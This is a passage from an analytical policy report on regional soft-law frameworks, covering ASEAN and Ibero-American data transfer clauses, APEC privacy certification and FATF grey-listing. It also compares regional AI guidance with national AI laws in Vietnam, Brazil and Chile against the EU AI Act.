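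Authorities can also reach similar results without a network. In August 2023, Kenya suspended Worldcoin, which offered people cryptocurrency for eye scans. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred the company from paying for scans, and Indonesia suspended it that May. The three countries share no regional framework, and Indonesia relied mainly on its rules for registering online services. News of one investigation may have prompted the next, or the practice may have alarmed officials in each country independently.

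### Can capacity come later?

Supporters of regional frameworks can answer that a common text has to come before enforcement. An authority cannot hire investigators until a law creates it, and Germany, whose enforcement looks strong today, has been building its system since the 1970s. Brazil gives this argument some support. Its authority had no staff in 2020 and issued its first fine in 2023. In September 2025 the government made it a full regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. Four months later the European Commission, which examines the regulator as well as the law, granted Brazil an adequacy decision.

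Enforcement also varies inside the EU, where every member applies the same binding regulation. Germany, for example, has a separate authority in each state. Those with larger budgets got companies to write more readable privacy policies, but budgets made no difference to how much the policies disclosed. This is probably because anyone can check whether a policy contains a required item, while judging readability takes time and expertise. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2024) links such results to a more general interaction between regulators' enforcement and companies' compliance. If the same holds elsewhere, small authorities can get companies to comply with simple, visible duties long before they can enforce the rest of the law.

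However, uneven enforcement within the EU doesn't make the larger gap with other countries unimportant. In Yu and colleagues' data, Germany and Spain differ by about one tracker connection per site, while the average gap between these two and the other eight countries is almost five.

A researcher would have to follow each authority from its first year to tell slow growth from mimicry, counting investigations, orders and repeat offenses as well as fines. If the text-first argument is right, activity should rise as staff gain experience. Ghana's first nine years fit mimicry better. Brazil's record fits growth so far, but it covers only six years. Mexico abolished its authority in 2025, which shows that a country can also lose capacity it has already built.

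## Model contracts, certification and blacklists

A regional framework can change what companies do without changing a statute. Model contracts give companies wording they can use immediately, and certification lets them prove good practice to customers and regulators. A public blacklist of badly performing countries has a wider reach because it can make banks wary of a whole economy. None of these instruments creates a treaty duty, and only blacklists have had large effects.

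### Contracts between countries with different laws

In January 2021, ASEAN's digital ministers approved model clauses that companies can put into their contracts when they send personal data abroad. ASEAN (2021) gives the example of an online shop in Singapore that sells something to a customer in Malaysia and hires a Malaysian delivery firm. The shop has to send the firm the customer's name, address and phone number. The clauses work as follows:

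1. The companies choose one of two versions. One is for a contractor that only handles data on the sender's behalf, like the delivery firm, and the other is for a recipient that will use the data for its own purposes.
2. They copy the compulsory clauses into their contract and decide which optional ones to add.
3. The shop promises that it collected the data lawfully. A sender in a country without a data protection law promises instead that, where practicable, it told people what the data was for and got their consent.
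4. The delivery firm promises to follow the shop's instructions, keep the data secure, report breaches to the shop and hold any subcontractor to the same duties.
5. If the firm breaks these promises, the shop can stop sending data and eventually end the contract.

The clauses are binding under ordinary contract law. The Malaysian firm owes these duties to the shop even if Malaysian law requires less, and a company in Laos can take on similar duties although Laos has no general data protection law. Supporters of the interoperability view recommend this approach.

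People whose data is transferred under the contract are in a weaker position. They can enforce only a few of its clauses, and only if the relevant national law lets people enforce a contract they aren't party to. National law overrides the clauses when the two conflict, so the clauses can't exempt a transfer from a data localization rule. ASEAN also says the clauses don't commit any regulator to act in a particular way.

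The clauses require more than ASEAN's 2016 principles do on data breaches, but less on how data may be used. A recipient that uses the data for itself can be bound to the stated purposes, but that term is optional.

The ASEAN clauses draw partly on EU law. ASEAN names the GDPR among its models and wants transferred data to have "essentially equivalent" protection, which is the EU's test for adequacy. In 2023 and 2024, ASEAN and the European Commission published a two-part guide comparing the ASEAN clauses with the EU's standard ones. The guide saves work for companies that need both, but it doesn't provide mutual recognition, and the ASEAN clauses alone don't satisfy the GDPR.

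The Ibero-American network's model clauses are closer to the EU's than ASEAN's are. Most of them are compulsory, whereas many of ASEAN's are optional, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Guía Conjunta sobre las Cláusulas Contractuales Modelo*. Only the Ibero-American set has specific rules on sensitive data, children and automated decisions, and it does more to help companies contest government access to data. ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a joint guide to the two sets on 17 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Ministers adopted guide on Association of Southeast Asian Nations*.

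### Which regulators accept the clauses

A company has more reason to use a model contract if it knows its regulator will accept it. Each regulator has had to decide separately whether to accept these contracts.

| Country | Clauses | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | ASEAN | Published guidance on using them under Singapore's law |
| Brunei | ASEAN | Presented them to businesses as voluntary guidance, 2022 |
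| Thailand | ASEAN | Accepted them in its transfer rules, 2023 |
| Peru | Ibero-American | Adopted them, 2022 |
| Uruguay | Ibero-American | Suggested that companies use them, December 2022 |
| Argentina | Ibero-American | Approved them, October 2023 |

Global Compliance News' *Adopting the ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses for Cross Border Data Transfers* (2021) lists four clarifications and changes that Singapore's guidance makes to fit the clauses to national law. Brunei's entry is based on a notice from its regulator, AITI, titled *ASEAN Data Management Framework and Model Contractual Clauses on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2022). Colombia's regulator, the SIC, has consulted on a draft about the Ibero-American clauses.

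Argentina provides unusually direct evidence of regional influence. Its resolution approves the network's clauses for transfers to countries without adequate protection and cites their earlier adoption in Uruguay and Peru, according to the law firm Beccar Varela's *Resolution No. 198/2023* (2023). That citation is close to a drafting record, which most data protection statutes lack. Adoption was probably easier because a regulator can approve a model contract by resolution, without a vote in parliament.

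A regulator that accepts one set of model clauses can still accept others. Uruguay's regulator had already recommended its own minimum content for transfer contracts in 2021. In a later resolution on a third set of clauses, from the Council of Europe, it says it suggested the Ibero-American ones because they gave the guarantees that Uruguayan law requires (URCDP's *Aprobación Cláusulas Contractuales Consejo de Europa* (2026)). Uruguayan companies gain more lawful ways to send data, but the region doesn't necessarily move toward a single contract.

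Few companies seem to use the ASEAN clauses. The Singapore Fintech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) reports a survey of 109 organizations from November 2024 to March 2025. Of these, 58 percent relied on contracts to send data abroad, but only 13 percent used ASEAN's clauses. More than three quarters of those with transfer contracts (about 49 of 63) had therefore chosen other wording. Most respondents were banks or financial technology firms and nearly two thirds were large, so many probably had their own lawyers and contracts. Smaller firms may gain more from a free template but are less likely to have heard of it.

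### Certification under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules

Certification checks a company's practices instead of the wording of its contracts. APEC created the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) in 2011, and Yang explains how the scheme works in *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*. Participating governments jointly approve certifying bodies, called accountability agents, which may be private firms or public agencies. An agent compares a company's privacy practices with the scheme's requirements, which have numbered 50, and certifies the company if it meets them. The company must confirm its compliance every year. If it falls short, the agent can suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicize the failure, impose a financial penalty or refer the case to a public authority.

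In 2022, seven of the nine participating APEC economies founded a separate forum to open the scheme to the rest of the world. By November 2025 it had ten members: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and Dubai's financial center, which has its own data protection law. The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* also lists Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom as associates, which face lighter entry conditions. Members must show that their legal systems fit the scheme's principles, but those principles are general enough to allow very different statutes.

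Companies have been slow to join. A little over 60 held a certificate in March 2023, twelve years after the scheme began, and 75 did in July 2024. Yang found that American agents had certified 51 of those 75, and Singapore's had certified six. The new forum launched its own version in June 2025 with about 100 companies and reports 30 percent growth over the next nine months, which would bring the total to about 130 (Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026)). The forum's figures also include a second certificate for contractors, so part of the increase since 2024 may come from the broader count.

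In *Industry Perspective*, Latch (2023) used a survey, interviews and a roundtable to study the low uptake on behalf of the Singapore members of APEC's business advisory council. Only slightly more than half of respondents knew of the scheme. Companies also mentioned the small number of participating countries, the cost, weak client demand and the fear that an accountability agent would be one more body that could penalize them. A certificate doesn't replace national law, so a company has to pay for compliance with both. Small firms usually chose a national trust mark, even when a certifier offered it together with the scheme's certificate.

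In what may be the most telling answer, 75 percent of respondents said they had no difficulty moving personal data across borders, mostly because contracts already worked. In the fintech survey, 73 percent expected data transfer restrictions to raise their costs, but they were predicting the effect of stringent rules rather than reporting their experience, so the two results may not conflict. The fintech association also supports the certificate, and an employee of Mastercard, which holds one, helped shape the association's report.

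Legal recognition gives the certificate part of its value. Japan and Singapore both let companies send personal data to a certified recipient abroad, and Bermuda and Dubai's financial center now recognize the certificate too. One company in Latch's study noticed more clients asking for it, particularly in Japan and Singapore. This fits the idea that companies want a certificate where it has legal effect, although one company's experience is weak evidence.

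Yang thinks the scheme could bring national laws together by starting with companies. If large companies follow the same standard, governments will have less need for divergent rules, and more of them may accept the certificate in law. Japan and Singapore have begun to recognize it, but each kept its own statute, so this does not show convergence. Companies also have little reason to pay for a certificate that few governments recognize, and while few companies hold it, governments have little reason to recognize it.

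From April 2027 the scheme will have 57 requirements instead of 50, including new ones on risk assessment, breach notification and children's data. The changes should bring it closer to recent national laws and could persuade more regulators to accept it, but they will also make certification harder for the small firms that already find it too expensive.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

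The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how much pressure a non-binding standard can create. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. In 2025 it had 40 members, 38 of them countries. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies. One of these bodies covers every ASEAN member, several together cover Africa, and two cover Latin America and the Caribbean. The states that have moved slowly on data protection therefore also belong to this system.

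The FATF puts pressure on a country in stages:

1. **Standards.** Its 40 recommendations tell countries, among other things, to make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, to have banks identify their customers, and to create an agency that receives reports of suspicious payments.
2. **Peer evaluation.** Experts from other countries study the laws, visit the country and publish a report. They rate compliance with each recommendation, and separately rate how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, such as investigations and confiscated money.
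3. **Follow-up.** The country reports back on what it has fixed, more often if its results were poor.
4. **Review for listing.** In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country could face this step if, for example, it failed at least 20 of the 40 recommendations. It normally had a year to improve first.
5. **Public listing.** A country that still has serious gaps agrees to an action plan and goes on what people call the *grey list*. The FATF reviews progress three times a year and sends a team to check before it removes the country. A much shorter *blacklist* names the countries against which it asks others to take protective measures.

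South Africa's evaluation, published in October 2021, found that the country fell short on 20 recommendations. In August 2022 the government introduced a bill that amended several laws at once, and the president signed it that December. By comparison, parliament took four years to pass the data protection bill of 2009. The new law didn't prevent the FATF from listing South Africa in February 2023, because many of the gaps were in investigation and prosecution. The FATF removed the country from the list in October 2025, after it had completed 22 agreed actions.

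### Did listing change laws?

The timing of legislation in Southeast Asia suggests outside pressure just as strongly. The FATF put the Philippines on its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, then threatened to impose countermeasures from 30 September 2001. The president signed the country's first law against money laundering on 29 September.

Evaluators criticized the terrorist-financing laws of Thailand and Indonesia in 2007 and 2008. The FATF put both countries on its grey list in 2010 and moved them to a more serious category in February 2012 because they had made too little progress. Both had new terrorist-financing laws by March 2013. Thailand did not pass its data protection law until 2019, and Indonesia did not pass its own until 2022.

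The UN Security Council had already created a binding duty in this field in September 2001, when it ordered all states to make terrorist financing a crime. In Thailand and Indonesia, a year in the FATF's more serious category did more to close the gaps than over a decade under that duty. But the FATF's demands may have carried more weight because they repeated a duty that governments had already accepted, so soft law can't take all the credit.

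The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) tested the effect of blacklisting across many countries in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She used survival analysis to estimate how listing changes the chance that a country without a given law will pass one in the next period. Listed countries became significantly more likely to make terrorist financing a crime. Morse also found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, and she argues that this threat drives governments to act.

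The result is hard to interpret because the FATF doesn't choose countries at random. Listed countries start with weaker laws and often receive drafting help at the same time, as governments did with cybercrime laws. But comparing listed and unlisted countries may understate the FATF's influence, because some unlisted governments passed laws to stay off the list.

### What listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and used a machine-learning method to select which other differences between countries to control for.

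| Type of inflow | Estimated fall, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% |
| Portfolio investment (shares and bonds) | 2.9% |
| Other investment, such as bank loans | 3.6% |
| **All capital inflows** | **7.6%** |

The three parts add up to more than the total because the study estimated each one separately. The total is very large, and other research points to smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. An earlier study of 126 countries from 1996 to 2014, by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, found no general effect of listing on capital flows.

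The estimates differ partly because they cover different flows, periods and lists. Countries may also be listed when corruption or political trouble is already driving investors away, which would make listing look more harmful than it is. Even without a precise estimate, fear of listing can be enough to make a government act if its banks warn that foreign partners may close their accounts.

### Objections to the FATF

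The system may produce laws faster than it changes behavior. The FATF's own *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) put the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations at 76 percent, up from 36 percent in 2012, but found that many still struggled to use them effectively. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, in more than 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for the proper identification that the standards require. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, which had faced more pressure.

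These results show how hard it is to align practice, but they don't show that the FATF is worse than the alternatives. Its evaluators at least try to measure whether the laws work. No regional data protection framework requires such an assessment.

Charities have a stronger complaint. Until 2016, the FATF's eighth recommendation described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Some governments used this to justify tight control of civil society, and banks closed or delayed charities' accounts to avoid risk. In late 2020, while Uganda was on the grey list, its authorities froze the accounts of several civil society groups for a few months over alleged terrorist financing. The FATF began reviewing such unintended consequences in 2021, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation to call for focused measures that do not disrupt legitimate charities.

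Poorer countries bear much of the burden because they have fewer specialists and because banks lose little by dropping a small market. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that the next round of listing would concentrate on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors. It now reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years to improve instead of one.

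Only seven of the 86 countries under review have a full say in the FATF's rules as full members: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. The rest take part mainly through the regional bodies. The FATF has never listed the United States, also a member, even though evaluators gave it the lowest rating for transparency of company ownership in 2016. But membership doesn't guarantee protection, since the FATF has listed two other members, South Africa and Turkey.

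### Why the three cases differ

| | Benefit to those who take part | Regular outside review | Loss for those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clauses | Ready-made wording, sometimes with a regulator's approval | None | Small, since other contracts work |
| Privacy certification | Easier transfers from a few countries, and clients' trust | Yearly, of companies | Small, since contracts are an alternative |
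| FATF | Easier dealings with foreign banks | Evaluations and follow-up, of countries | Public listing, costlier payments and possibly less investment |

Outside review alone doesn't seem to be enough. Certified companies are reviewed every year, yet few companies have joined. Critical evaluations of Thailand and Indonesia brought little change until the FATF added public pressure. Private benefit alone isn't enough either. The ASEAN clauses are free and useful, but most companies with transfer contracts use something else.

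The loss from staying out therefore looks decisive, and its size depends on the available alternatives. A company that ignores the ASEAN clauses can write its own contract, but a country can't replace its banks' connections to New York and London. The loss also has to follow from poor performance, and banks find the FATF's list credible because of its evaluations. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, listing adds a penalty for weak rules, and review makes those rules harder to hide.

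The FATF also relies on banks. It has no power over them, but they pay attention to its list because they risk heavy fines at home if they handle criminal money. The EU's adequacy decisions are a partial equivalent in data protection, since companies risk GDPR fines for unlawful transfers, but a country without such a decision can still receive data under a contract.

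## Regional AI guidance and the national AI laws that followed

Regional AI guidance carries no pressure like the FATF's. Southeast Asia has voluntary guides, Africa has a continental strategy, and Latin America has ministerial declarations. All date from 2023 or later, so there is little evidence yet of how companies and regulators respond. But some national laws and bills are detailed enough to compare with the regional texts and with the main rival source, the EU AI Act of 2024. That act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and similar tools.

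### What ASEAN recommends

ASEAN (2024) wrote its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* for organizations that build or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend rather than generate text and images. Adoption is voluntary. Its seven principles are transparency, fairness, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability, and robustness.

Its most practical advice is to match human involvement to risk. An organization first assesses how much harm a system could do, then chooses one of three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", a person makes each final decision; with a "human over the loop", a person supervises and can step in; and with a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone.

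The guide recommends that governments train workers, support start-ups, fund research, inform the public and promote tools that help companies follow it. It does not recommend passing an AI law. As with data protection, some of the content came from a member state. According to Privacy World, a legal blog, ASEAN adapted the guide's risk assessment template from one by Singapore's data protection authority.

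The 2025 sequel on generative AI is for policymakers and covers nine areas, two of which, incidents and testing, matter for safety requirements (ASEAN, 2025). ASEAN suggests that members develop a common understanding of what counts as an incident and how to track and report it. It also suggests regional testing benchmarks that reflect local languages and a list of preferred evaluation tools. It presents both areas as "areas for ASEAN to explore", so the guide contains no reporting deadline or required test. ASEAN also discusses risks from the most advanced models, but leaves them for future consideration because they "are not widespread in ASEAN at this time".

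On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is voluntary and non-binding. It supports ASEAN's existing groups of digital officials by pooling expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice. In January 2026, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* reported that Malaysia would host the secretariat. The network could help small ministries without AI specialists, but it can't order a company to test a model or report an incident.

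In July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general described the 2024 guide as a "baseline standard" for the region (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). Members are free to ignore the guide, although a baseline usually means a minimum that everyone meets. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), a study from the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, had already warned that the voluntary approach gives organizations flexibility but could make the guide ineffective.

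### Vietnam's law

Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal published an English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The procedure for a new system is as follows:

1. The provider, meaning whoever offers the system under its own name or brand, classifies it as high, medium or low risk. A medium-risk system is one that could mislead people who don't realize they are dealing with AI.
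2. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a file and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology before anyone uses the system.
3. A high-risk system must also pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the law's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, records and human oversight. For some systems, only a registered outside body can do this. For the rest, providers may assess themselves.
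4. If a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities.

Vietnam's implementing decree of April 2026 requires providers and deployers to report urgent incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days, then send a follow-up report within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The law firm also found that in early June the online portal for notifications did not yet exist and the government had announced no formal alternative.

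Vietnam's prime minister signed the list of high-risk AI systems on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August. The list has 46 systems, according to Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) counts 31 of them in transport. The others are in education, healthcare, banking, court proceedings, and ethnic affairs and religion.

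The list is narrower than the law's definition of high risk suggests. In healthcare, it covers surgical systems and surgical robots but not software that helps diagnose patients. Many entries apply only if the AI's output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. A bank could therefore avoid the heaviest duties by having an employee review each automated loan decision. Whether that protects borrowers depends on how strictly the regulator interprets "meaningful".

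Most listed systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those already operating in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google requested an 18-month moratorium, according to Kashyap (2026) in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*.

The law leaves fines to a later decree. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an earlier draft tied them to a company's revenue, as the EU Act does. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) describes fines of up to 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. It is unclear whether that decree covers the AI law. If it does, the fines would be trivial for a large foreign company, but the power to suspend a system would still matter.

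### Where Vietnam's rules came from

Timing can't show whether the drafters of Vietnam's AI law followed ASEAN or the EU. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* notes that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their guide on the same day that EU governments approved the technical details of the AI Act. Vietnam's law came 22 months later, so its drafters could have consulted both.

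ASEAN's 2024 guide and the Vietnamese law both define an AI system as machine-based, with varying levels of autonomy. The Vietnamese definition adds that a system can adapt after deployment, that its objectives may be implicit, and that its outputs include "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. All three additions appear in both the EU Act's definition and the OECD's 2023 definition, which the EU largely adopted, so Vietnam may have taken them from either.

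Other terms in the Vietnamese law can be traced more clearly to the EU. The law defines a provider by the name or trademark on the product, as the EU Act does, whereas ASEAN's guide defines developers, deployers and users but not providers. The law requires systems to allow for human oversight and intervention but doesn't mention the guide's three arrangements for oversight, which one might expect to find there if the guide had shaped the rules.

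On 21 November 2025, Vietnam's government presented a bill with four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, medium and low), VietNamNet reported, a scheme that closely resembles the EU's. The version that passed 19 days later has three levels and a separate list of prohibited acts. Two of these acts, manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm and exploiting vulnerable groups, correspond to bans in the EU Act. The law also prohibits creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which has no corresponding ban in the EU Act.

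A rough checklist shows how similar the two laws are. Both the Vietnamese law and the EU Act have:

- a definition of "provider" based on name or trademark
- banned uses
- an official list of high-risk uses
- conformity assessment
- a duty to report serious incidents
- machine-readable marks on AI-generated content
- a local representative for some foreign providers.

Only the EU Act has duties for general-purpose models. Only Vietnam requires notification of medium-risk systems, and only Vietnam makes whoever uses a high-risk system pay for the damage it causes even if they followed the rules. The laws therefore share 7 of 10 features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.7. A longer list would probably lower the score, because they differ on many details, including which uses count as high-risk. ASEAN's guides create none of these duties, although the 2025 guide discusses incident reporting, testing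 and ways to identify AI-generated content.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) finds that many of the Vietnamese law's concepts were "lifted" from the EU Act. The state news agency's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025) names South Korea as another model for the safeguards and Japan as a model for promoting the industry. South Korea's law shares features with the EU's, so some European ideas may have reached Vietnam through South Korea.

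The omission of general-purpose models matters most for AI safety. The Vietnamese law mentions them only as something the state should develop and support. A public chatbot would probably count as medium-risk, so its provider would have to tell people they are talking to an AI and report serious incidents. But the company that trained the underlying model would have no specific duty to test it for dangerous abilities before release.

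### A shared floor and different national paths

No other ASEAN member appears to have a comparable statute. The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu compares four ASEAN members in a forthcoming article, *Global Norms, Diverse Paths*. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). The table combines Liu's categories with more recent news.

| Country | Approach | Status in late 2026 |
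|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Comprehensive law | In force, with most high-risk duties due in 2027 |
| Thailand | Draft law | Not yet passed when Liu wrote |
| Malaysia | AI governance bill, alongside existing sector laws | Due in parliament in early 2027 |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and existing laws | In operation |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting signature in September |
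| Philippines | Initiatives spread across several agencies | No single framework in June |

The entries for Malaysia and Indonesia come from Kashyap. The description of the Philippines comes from *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026), which warns that ASEAN's non-binding approach could leave people better protected in some countries than in others.

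Liu finds that ASEAN's guides establish a "voluntary normative floor", and that the four countries agree on principles but differ sharply on which systems their rules cover, how they classify risk, who regulates and who pays for harm. None reproduces the EU's framework. Liu argues that the countries adapt shared ideas selectively, and that ASEAN's approach is largely meant to work this way.

This is compatible with Rajah & Tann's account, since a country can borrow many EU concepts without reproducing the whole system. But it is limited evidence that ASEAN's guides influenced national laws. Liu notes that the floor largely matches principles from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, so ASEAN's members might have agreed on the same principles without a regional guide. The guides' influence is also hard to test if national differences count as a success, and Acharya's concept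 of localization has the same problem.

Liu also argues that having an AI law is a poor measure of a country's ability to govern AI, and Singapore's oversight of banks illustrates this. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI and published good practices, such as testing AI systems before and after they go into use and asking suppliers to report changes to their models. According to Kashyap, the authority can't fine a bank merely for departing from this voluntary guidance, but it can check for the practices during inspections and examine a bank more closely if it falls short. ASEAN's guides aren't backed by a regulator with such powers.

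Governments haven't settled how similar their rules should become. At a forum in Hanoi in August 2026, experts from ASEAN, the EU, the OECD and elsewhere stressed that no single model of AI governance suits every country (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam calls for AI development grounded in rule of law, transparency*, 2026). A month later, ASEAN's economic officials called for a common policy on responsible AI (VOV, *DEFA sắp được ký kết*, 2026). Liu expects the next challenge to be interoperability rather than uniform laws. One obstacle is that governments may mean different things by "trustworthy" AI. Some judge a system by its transparency and oversight, and a shared test would help them agree. It would do little for governments that judge a system by the country it comes from.

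### Africa: a strategy before the laws

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy is non-binding and as much about development as regulation. It calls for investment in skills, data and computing power, and advises governments to adapt existing laws and look for gaps. Under its 2025 to 2030 plan, governments are supposed to spend the first two years writing national strategies, setting up institutions and raising money, and core projects start in 2028.

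The most visible follow-up was a summit in Kigali in April 2025, where dozens of governments backed an Africa Declaration on AI and a proposed $60 billion investment fund. Like the strategy, the declaration doesn't require governments to pass laws.

More than a dozen African countries had national AI strategies or policies by the end of 2025. Some were older than the AU's strategy, including those of Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023). None of the countries with a strategy or policy appears to have had a general AI statute by the end of 2025, though Nigerian legislators had introduced several bills since 2023 and Egypt planned a law. This leaves very little national AI law to compare with the AU strategy. The lack of statutes isn't a failure of the strategy, because its first phase is mainly about developing strategies and institutions.

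Data protection laws already regulate some uses of AI. Kenya's 2019 act, for example, restricts important decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, and the GDPR has a similar rule. Africa's earliest binding limits on AI therefore come partly from Europe and predate the AU strategy by several years.

### Latin America: bills before the declarations

Latin American ministers adopted a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in October 2023, and more declarations followed in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024. The texts commit governments to cooperation and to broad principles such as transparency, human rights and attention to the region's languages and cultures. They don't define risk classes or set duties for companies.

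UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helped organize the Santiago meeting. It also offers governments an AI readiness assessment, which covers a country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure, and produces recommendations. Chile was one of the first countries to complete it. Unlike the FATF's evaluations, the assessment has no pass mark and no penalty for poor results.

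Some of the region's main laws and bills are older than the declarations:

- **Peru** passed a short law to promote AI in July 2023. A regulation of September 2025 added banned uses and duties for high-risk ones.
- **Brazil's** main bill dates from May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.
- **Chile's** government introduced its bill in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.
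- **El Salvador** passed a law in February 2025 that mainly promotes investment and creates a national AI agency.

The Santiago declaration can't have prompted Peru's law or Brazil's bill, since both came first. Chile's bill came later, but Chile hosted the meeting, so the same officials may have shaped both the declaration and the bill. Singapore's role in ASEAN's frameworks makes it similarly hard to tell whether those frameworks influenced Singapore's own policy.

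### Comparing the laws and bills

The table compares Vietnam's law with the Brazilian and Chilean bills, which are the most detailed in Latin America. The bold text shows whether each rule resembles the regional guidance, the EU AI Act or neither.

| | Vietnam, law of 2025 | Brazil, Senate text of 2024 | Chile, government bill of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs. **EU** | Similar. **EU** | Similar. **EU** |
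| Risk classes | High, medium and low, plus banned acts. **Partly EU** | Banned and high-risk uses. **EU** | Unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. **EU** |
| Duties before release | Notification for medium and high risk. **Neither for medium risk.** Conformity assessment for high risk. **EU** | Impact assessment for high risk. **Partly EU** | Self-classification and safeguards, without prior approval. **Partly EU** |
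| Incident reporting | Serious incidents, for all systems. **EU, but broader** | Serious incidents. **EU** | Serious incidents. **EU** |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties. **Neither** | Separate duties, with more for models that pose systemic risks. **EU** | No specific duties. **Neither** |
| Regulator | Ministry of Science and Technology. **Neither** | Data protection authority coordinates other regulators. **Neither** | Future data protection agency. **Neither** |
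| Penalties | Left to a decree. **Neither** | Up to 50 million reais or 2% of revenue in Brazil. **Neither** | Up to about $1.5 million. **Neither** |

No rule in the table matches only the regional guidance, partly because the guidance contains few specific rules that drafters could copy, such as reporting deadlines or lists of high-risk uses. The comparison therefore shows where the detailed rules probably came from, but can't rule out that regional discussions persuaded governments to legislate.

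The rows marked "neither" often reflect a country's earlier choices. Brazil's maximum fine follows its data protection law, which also uses 50 million reais and 2 percent. Chile's bill relies on the country's data protection agency, whose delay could also hold up enforcement of the AI rules.

### Does the pattern resemble data protection?

So far, governments have again taken much of their detailed law from Europe, while keeping their own institutions and adding rules that suit national priorities. Vietnam, for example, has a high-risk category for ethnic affairs and religion that is not on the EU's list, much as its data protection law imposes duties on individuals that the GDPR does not.

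The EU AI Act, however, offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision to countries that follow it. A Vietnamese company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must meet the EU's requirements whatever Vietnam's law contains. A reward of that kind therefore can't explain why governments have borrowed from the Act so far. A simpler explanation is that the EU had published a complete statute when other governments needed one. Companies that already follow EU rules could also spread those rules through lobbying, as Bradford's theory predicts, but in Vietnam at least one association of such companies asked for a delay instead.

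ASEAN also acted earlier this time, publishing its first AI guide before any member had a comprehensive AI law. The guide has therefore had a better chance to influence national laws than the data protection framework did, and most members have yet to write their AI laws. But only one of the eleven members has passed such a law, which is not enough to measure convergence, and two years is a short time compared with the older fields. Thailand and Indonesia passed their data protection laws three and six years after ASEAN's framework.

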